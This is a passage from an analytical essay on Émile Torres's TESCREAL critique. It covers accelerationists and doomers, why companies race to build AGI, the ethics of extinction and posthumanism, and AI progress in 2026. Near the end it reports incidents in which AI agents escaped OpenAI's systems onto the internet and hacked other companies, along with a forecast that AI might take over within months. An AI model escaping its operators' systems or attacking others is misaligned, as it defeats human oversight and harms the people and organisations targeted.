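Effective accelerationism emerged after the seven movements, and Torres treats it as a variant of them. Its intellectual leader is Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in 2023. Verdon named his company Extropic and has said he wants a future with "a pinch of cosmism". Other accelerationists talk about a "techno-capitalist singularity". Torres asked Marx to imagine a five-by-four-foot map of ideologies, with accelerationists and longtermists about an inch apart and AI ethics researchers such as Gebru and Emily Bender three feet away. On this view, the accelerationists and the doomers belong to the same ideological family, despite their quarrel. Robert Wright also asked Torres that month, on Nonzero (2023), whether the two camps are more aligned than they seem.

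Torres grants that the camps disagree about the state. Many longtermists come from a libertarian tradition, but Bostrom and others realised that markets are bad at preventing human extinction, because everyone benefits from prevention whether or not they pay for it. They came to accept regulation of a few very powerful technologies. Accelerationists would rather spread AGI among many competing groups, so that several good actors can hold back each bad one. Someone on Twitter asked what to call a person who is an accelerationist about everything except AGI and a few other technologies. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered "doomer". His answer is strong evidence for Torres's thesis that the movements belong together.

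The camps also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Doomers argue that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a clever enough AI will try to make itself cleverer, and each improvement will make the next one easier. The AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks, days or even minutes. Accelerationists think such rapid self-improvement is implausible, and without it they see little reason to expect extinction.

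Finally, longtermists want to maximise moral value, such as happiness or knowledge, whereas accelerationists care more about energy use. Accelerationists base this on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who suggests that matter tends to organise itself in ways that dissipate energy more efficiently. They conclude that a civilisation obeys "the will of the universe" by growing and burning as much energy as it can. Torres points out that we can't infer what ought to happen from what does happen.

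Torres considers these differences small compared with the shared dream of AGI, merging with machines and settling space. DAIR quotes Torres calling the two visions "more or less identical". But an accelerationist would count a universe full of unconscious machines burning energy as a success, while a longtermist who wants happiness would consider it worthless. The disagreement about risk matters even more, because people who hope for the same distant future can want opposite things from governments now. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, and Torres also supports a moratorium. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes Andreessen describing deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". On current policy, Torres and Yudkowsky are much closer to each other than either is to Andreessen.

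### Who counts

Andreessen denies that he is a utopian. Torres responds by reading what Andreessen writes about the future, which is reasonable because a person's denial doesn't settle whether a label fits. Still, Andreessen fits only part of the acronym. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* treats his remark about murder as longtermist, but the deaths he has in mind come from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Those kill people now, so someone could make his argument without caring about the far future.

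Torres told Marx that Musk probably already wanted to colonise space when he found a moral justification for it in longtermism. That seems likely, but it makes the ideology more of an excuse than a cause in his case, and Gebru and Torres's explanation of the race to AGI depends on it being a cause.

Effective altruists who fund only global health or animal welfare are the clearest test of who counts as a TESCREAList. In a list of answers to common questions, Torres denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a TESCREAList, and wrote that people who work only on poverty or animals "would not count". Excluding them answers much of Brennan's complaint, but it makes the acronym misleading, since the people left under EA are mostly longtermists, whom the L already covers. Shrimp welfare, the subject of a *Dystopia Now* episode in October 2025, shows why the line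 is hard to draw. Donors who pay for less painful deaths for shrimp multiply a small harm by an enormous number of animals, much as Yudkowsky does with dust specks, but they may have no interest in AGI or outer space.

Some people whom the acronym is supposed to cover don't recognise the grouping. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has "never in my life met a cosmist". The most developed objection from the left is "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", an essay by James Hughes, a transhumanist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh. They argue that critics have lumped incompatible philosophies into a single reactionary plot, and that the left needs a futurism of its own. They criticised the acronym again in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

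"Conspiracy" is too strong, because Gebru and Torres rely on public mailing lists, conferences and donations, and their argument doesn't require secret planning. The point about incompatible philosophies is harder to answer. Torres told Marx that libertarianism is "a key feature" of the whole movement, but Hughes wants many of the same technologies as the Extropians and nearly the opposite politics.

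Brennan also applies the same criticism to Torres, who once called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". For most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and now 96% do, largely because of the growth and technology that Torres would give up. On Marx's show, Torres took a more moderate position that most of Brennan's readers could agree with. Torres said that technology makes some things better and a lot of things worse, and that governments should regulate it to protect vulnerable people.

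Academics are still split over the concept in 2026. *Whose Safety?* adopts Gebru and Torres's account as its starting point. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the concept "highly polemical" and objected that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Lazar's objection about history deserves a fuller answer. In the 1950s, more than 30 years before the Extropians existed, the founders of AI research set out to build machines that could think, so the bundle can at most explain why that ambition came back with so much money and fervour behind it.

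## AGI and human extinction

### Why companies race to build AGI

Torres thinks ideology explains the origins of the companies now racing to build AGI. In January 2026 Willett and Torres devoted an episode, "Four Companies, Under AGI", to Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. In the notes they granted that profit motivates every company under capitalism, then asked why the richest technology companies care so much about AGI. Torres gave a fuller answer that November in *The Media Is Failing Us*, a guide for journalists. Torres (2026) wrote that the founders set up these companies to create a posthuman utopia, and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT came out in 2022.

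In an interview that Jacobin (2025) published and ZNetwork reposted, Torres told Henwood that AGI matters so much to that utopia because its supporters treat every problem as an engineering problem. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would be a super-engineer that could work out how to settle space, stop ageing and upload minds to computers. It could also multiply into a population that replaces humanity.

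The early history mostly supports Torres. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and anyone who only wanted to get rich had easier options. But founders need money, and the companies that supplied it didn't need a theory about posthumans, because a machine that can do most paid work would be enormously valuable to whoever owns it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Even Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), which takes Torres as its guide, grants that the drive to accumulate capital "clearly plays a central role".

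Musk's company, xAI, is the hardest case for Torres. Musk founded it in 2023. By then, according to Torres's own timeline, money was already a significant motive, and Torres had told Marx that Musk probably found in longtermism a justification for what he already wanted. Ideology explains why a few people chose to build AGI when that goal looked eccentric, but it explains much less about why the spending continues. A company whose leaders gave up hope of a posthuman future would still have customers, investors and rivals. Fear of rivals also drives the race. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable, because if one company doesn't build it, another will.

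### Harm from success and harm on the way

In episode 198, Torres told Marx that these ideologies are dangerous because their supporters might succeed in building utopia, or might do terrible harm while trying.

Torres expects that achieving the vision would be catastrophic for most people because it is so narrow. Marginalised communities would be even worse off, "if not outright exterminated". Like Yudkowsky, Torres fears a machine that nobody can control, but Torres also fears one that does exactly what its owners want. Better methods of control would not remove the second danger and could make it worse.

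Either camp could cause harm on the way to its goal. Torres said that accelerationists play down existential risks and don't care about the harm AI already does, and that neither camp said much about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. If the expected benefit is large enough, harm to people along the way can seem sad but acceptable. Andreessen counts the deaths that AI might prevent but says much less about those it might cause.

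Torres argues that doomers are dangerous because they would accept military strikes that risk nuclear war. Yudkowsky wrote something very close to this in a March 2023 article for *Time*, where he called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, keeps the basic plan. It proposes an international treaty to monitor the most powerful AI chips, with military force as a last resort against anyone who builds a dangerous data centre anyway.

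In *Fan Fic at the End of the World*, Willett and Torres (2025) discussed Yudkowsky and the new book, and promised listeners a dive into his "horrifying world". Torres reports Yudkowsky's position accurately, but the force Yudkowsky has in mind is a government enforcing an agreement. Governments have used force in similar ways before, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Whether it would be justified here depends mostly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If that is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky believes, a small risk of nuclear war is the lesser danger, but if the chance is one in 10,000, threatening war over a data centre is reckless. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI development, and anyone who does has to decide what should happen when a country ignores it.

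Willett and Torres have also discussed violence by individuals. In February 2026 they discussed the "brand of tech doomerism" of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs. In May they discussed a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home. In the episode notes, they suggested that Altman's own talk of AI killing everyone may be leading people who take him seriously to act in extreme ways. They also discussed the violence they see in Altman's vision of the future.

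The suggestion is plausible, since someone who believes that a company is about to kill their family has a motive for violence that most critics of technology lack. But the same reasoning applies just as much to Torres, who tells readers that these companies will probably end our species if they succeed. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) describes how people might resist a handover of power to AI, but says that they personally advocate only "debate and persuasion". Readers should take Torres at their word, and should do the same for Yudkowsky, who has also rejected violence by individuals.

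### Who would be left

Torres's term "pro-extinctionism" covers two very different outcomes. Our species could disappear and leave posthuman successors, or leave no successors at all. In *Human Extinction*, Torres calls the disappearance of the species "terminal extinction" and uses "final extinction" only when there are no successors. Some people would welcome final extinction because they think it would end human suffering or let nature recover. The people Torres criticises in Silicon Valley want a universe full of posthumans, so by their standards final extinction would be about the worst possible outcome.

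In March 2026, Willett and Torres discussed the ethics of human extinction and tied the subject to Silicon Valley. Torres had already told Henwood that a "pro-extinctionist stance" is a key part of the utopian vision there, and described two versions of it. Thiel wants people to become immortal but keep their bodies. A more common view, which Torres calls "digital eugenics", is that the posthumans who replace us should all be digital, whether uploaded human minds or separate AI systems.

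Some journalists call the preference for separate AI systems "AI successionism". Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the term hides how many people reject successionism but still want posthumans to take over, as long as they are transformed versions of us. Torres puts Altman in this group. Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and he signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies first.

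Musk has come closest to endorsing replacement. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The evidence that Thiel endorses replacement is weaker. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes Thiel's interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, who asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said that the question contained many others, and answered yes when Douthat asked again. Torres told Henwood that the hesitation reflected the movement's pro-extinctionism. But Thiel wants to change the human body completely, so he may have hesitated because he wondered whether the result would still be the human race.

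Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is even harder to classify. He has written that AI might allow radical changes to human biology and, someday, digital human minds. Torres accepts that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, but argues that it would die out anyway. Once people had created or become posthumans, ordinary humans would be useless to the beings in charge but would still use land, energy and materials that those beings could use for something else. Torres sees no reason why posthumans would keep us around for long, and so considers it "totally implausible" that we could create or become them without being replaced.

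This is a serious warning, and humanity's treatment of other species supports it. But it is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and Torres uses it to label people who hope for a different outcome. Someone who supports nuclear power and underestimates the chance of a meltdown isn't in favour of meltdowns. The prediction is also less certain than Torres suggests. A civilisation with the resources of a galaxy would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, so our survival would depend much more on its values than on how useful we were.

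Torres extends the charge to AI safety. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) starts from the early transhumanists' discovery that the technologies they needed for utopia could also kill everyone. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up whole fields of research. People who wanted the utopia found this unacceptable, so Yudkowsky and others tried to make superintelligence safe instead. Bostrom had defined existential risk so broadly that never reaching the utopia would itself count as a catastrophe. Researchers call an AI "aligned" if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe, so Torres concludes that an aligned AI, as the field first understood it, is one that delivers the posthuman utopia.

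Some people in the field still reason this way. Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, wrote in October 2026 that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But an engineer can work on alignment simply because they don't want an AI to kill their children, and "alignment" today usually means only that an AI does what people intend. Torres's claim would be false if it weren't limited to the field as "traditionally conceived".

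### When extinction is bad

Torres has an unusual view of extinction, which affects what they can object to. In a 2025 paper on superintelligence, Torres divides views on extinction into three groups. On an "equivalence view", extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. On a "further-loss view", it is also bad because of what the world loses afterwards, such as the happy lives people might have lived. Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better, though many would still condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

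People who hold a further-loss view of extinction and people who hold an equivalence view would both call it a horror if an AI killed everybody tomorrow. They disagree about a case in which everyone freely decides not to have children and the last generation dies peacefully in old age. Longtermists generally hold a further-loss view and would consider this an enormous disaster. Torres favours an equivalence view, so they don't think extinction without violence or suffering would be bad in itself, though they don't wish for it either.

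So Torres can oppose AGI for the sake of people alive today, without counting any future lives. But their view makes it harder to object to posthumans as such. If peaceful extinction with no successors wouldn't be bad in itself, it's hard to see why peaceful replacement by posthumans would be.

Torres's best objection is therefore about consent. They told Henwood that billionaires are trying to create a world run by posthumans with "zero input from the rest of humanity". In the October article on war, Torres asserts that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence to take over. Torres offers no survey to support such a sweeping claim, but the people who want the handover should bear the burden of proof.

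Transhumanists can reply that a change people choose for themselves isn't extinction. Someone who takes a drug to live for 200 years, then replaces a failing heart and later part of their brain, hasn't died at any point. If everyone did this, *Homo sapiens* might eventually disappear without any victims. Torres partly recognises this reply by distinguishing posthumans who are "extensions of us" from machines that displace us.

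It works best for gradual changes to a living person. It is weaker for uploading, which might make a copy while the original dies, and it doesn't apply to separate AI systems. It also requires a real right to refuse enhancement. If unenhanced people can't find work, own land or influence governments run by posthumans, many will accept enhancement only to avoid poverty. Transhumanists who sincerely want coexistence would need to explain how ordinary people would keep some power.

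### Doubting AGI and fearing it

Torres warns that AGI could end the species and also makes fun of people who keep saying it is about to arrive. Willett and Torres ended 2025 with an episode about old predictions for that year, which they introduced by asking whether AGI was right around the corner, "again". In April 2026 they interviewed Bender and Hanna about how technology companies market AI. In October they and Alexander Thomas discussed "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product and so helps advertise it. Willett and Torres argued in the notes that TESCREAL ideologies had made people debate AI in the companies' terms from the start.

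A person can consistently doubt that a project will succeed and oppose it in case it does. A failed attempt can also do harm, through the data centres it needs or through error-prone systems used by armies. But Torres now goes further, calling the situation urgent in *The Media Is Failing Us* and describing the TESCREAL worldview as an "immediate, grave danger" to humanity's future. These warnings only make sense if superintelligence has a real chance of arriving soon. By the standard of the October episode, they could count as criti-hype, because Torres takes seriously the companies' claim that they can build superintelligence.

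AI advances in 2026 have made the warnings more credible and undercut the jokes. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That month Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

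Older sceptical assessments have dated quickly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reported in July that some evidence showed progress slowing. A year later Altman said on a podcast that we are "in the singularity". University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) quoted experts who disagreed, partly because AI can't yet make itself smarter. They were right that nobody had seen runaway self-improvement, but in November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause, but many others remained sceptical.

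Evidence about whether people can control AI has also grown. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists incidents in which AI agents got out of OpenAI's systems and onto the internet, and in July hacked other companies. None of this shows that AI will kill everyone, and an agent that fails more than half of its freelance projects cannot yet do the work of a superhuman engineer. But the evidence makes the danger hard to dismiss as marketing. Bender and Gebru stress how often AI makes mistakes, for example in an October 2026 *Guardian* article that is on the show's reading list. However, a system can be both unreliable and powerful, which may be worse than either alone.

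### Holly Elmore and the charge of distraction

In November 2026, Elmore and the hosts discussed coherent extrapolated volition, a goal that Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for a superintelligence. The AI would act on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, but only where those wishes agreed. Willett and Torres present the idea as part of TESCREAL utopianism.

The proposal is attractive because the programmers wouldn't get to impose their own values. If people still rejected a posthuman future after thinking it through, an AI that faithfully followed the proposal wouldn't build one. But somebody has to decide what counts as being wiser, and a builder could use that decision to overrule what people actually say, blaming any refusal on ignorance. Torres sees a hint of this in Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a warning about extinction. Coxon suggested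 to the comedian Jon Stewart that people would eventually accept his vision of the future, and Stewart flatly disagreed.

Elmore doesn't fit neatly into Torres's picture of doomers and accelerationists as one family. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of another podcast, Shapira introduced her as someone who accused effective altruists, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Yudkowsky himself of selling out the cause.

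On *Dystopia Now* she also discussed whether talk of extinction is a distraction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that it is, because it draws the public's and regulators' attention away from the concentration of economic and computing power. In the 2023 episode, Marx gave the example of Britain, where the government promoted regulation aimed at far-off dangers while its deputy prime minister announced an AI "hit squad" to cut the number of public servants. Some people are also suspicious of the timing of the latest warnings. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that the warnings returned to the news just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

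Benthall also asks for more precision. He defines risk as the product of a hazard's probability, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. He grants that extinction would put an enormous amount at stake, but says that "AI" is a vague name for a hazard and that more mundane losses are far more likely. That's a fair complaint, though even a small probability of extinction can matter a great deal. A 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. Torres could accept this calculation on an equivalence view.

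The two concerns compete for regulators' time and money, and Brookings recommends dealing first with the more urgent harms because researchers' resources are limited. Elmore's remedy, a halt to training more powerful models, would help with only some of these harms. It might slow the building of data centres, but it wouldn't fix a biased system that a police force already uses. Auditing that system wouldn't stop a company from training a superintelligence.
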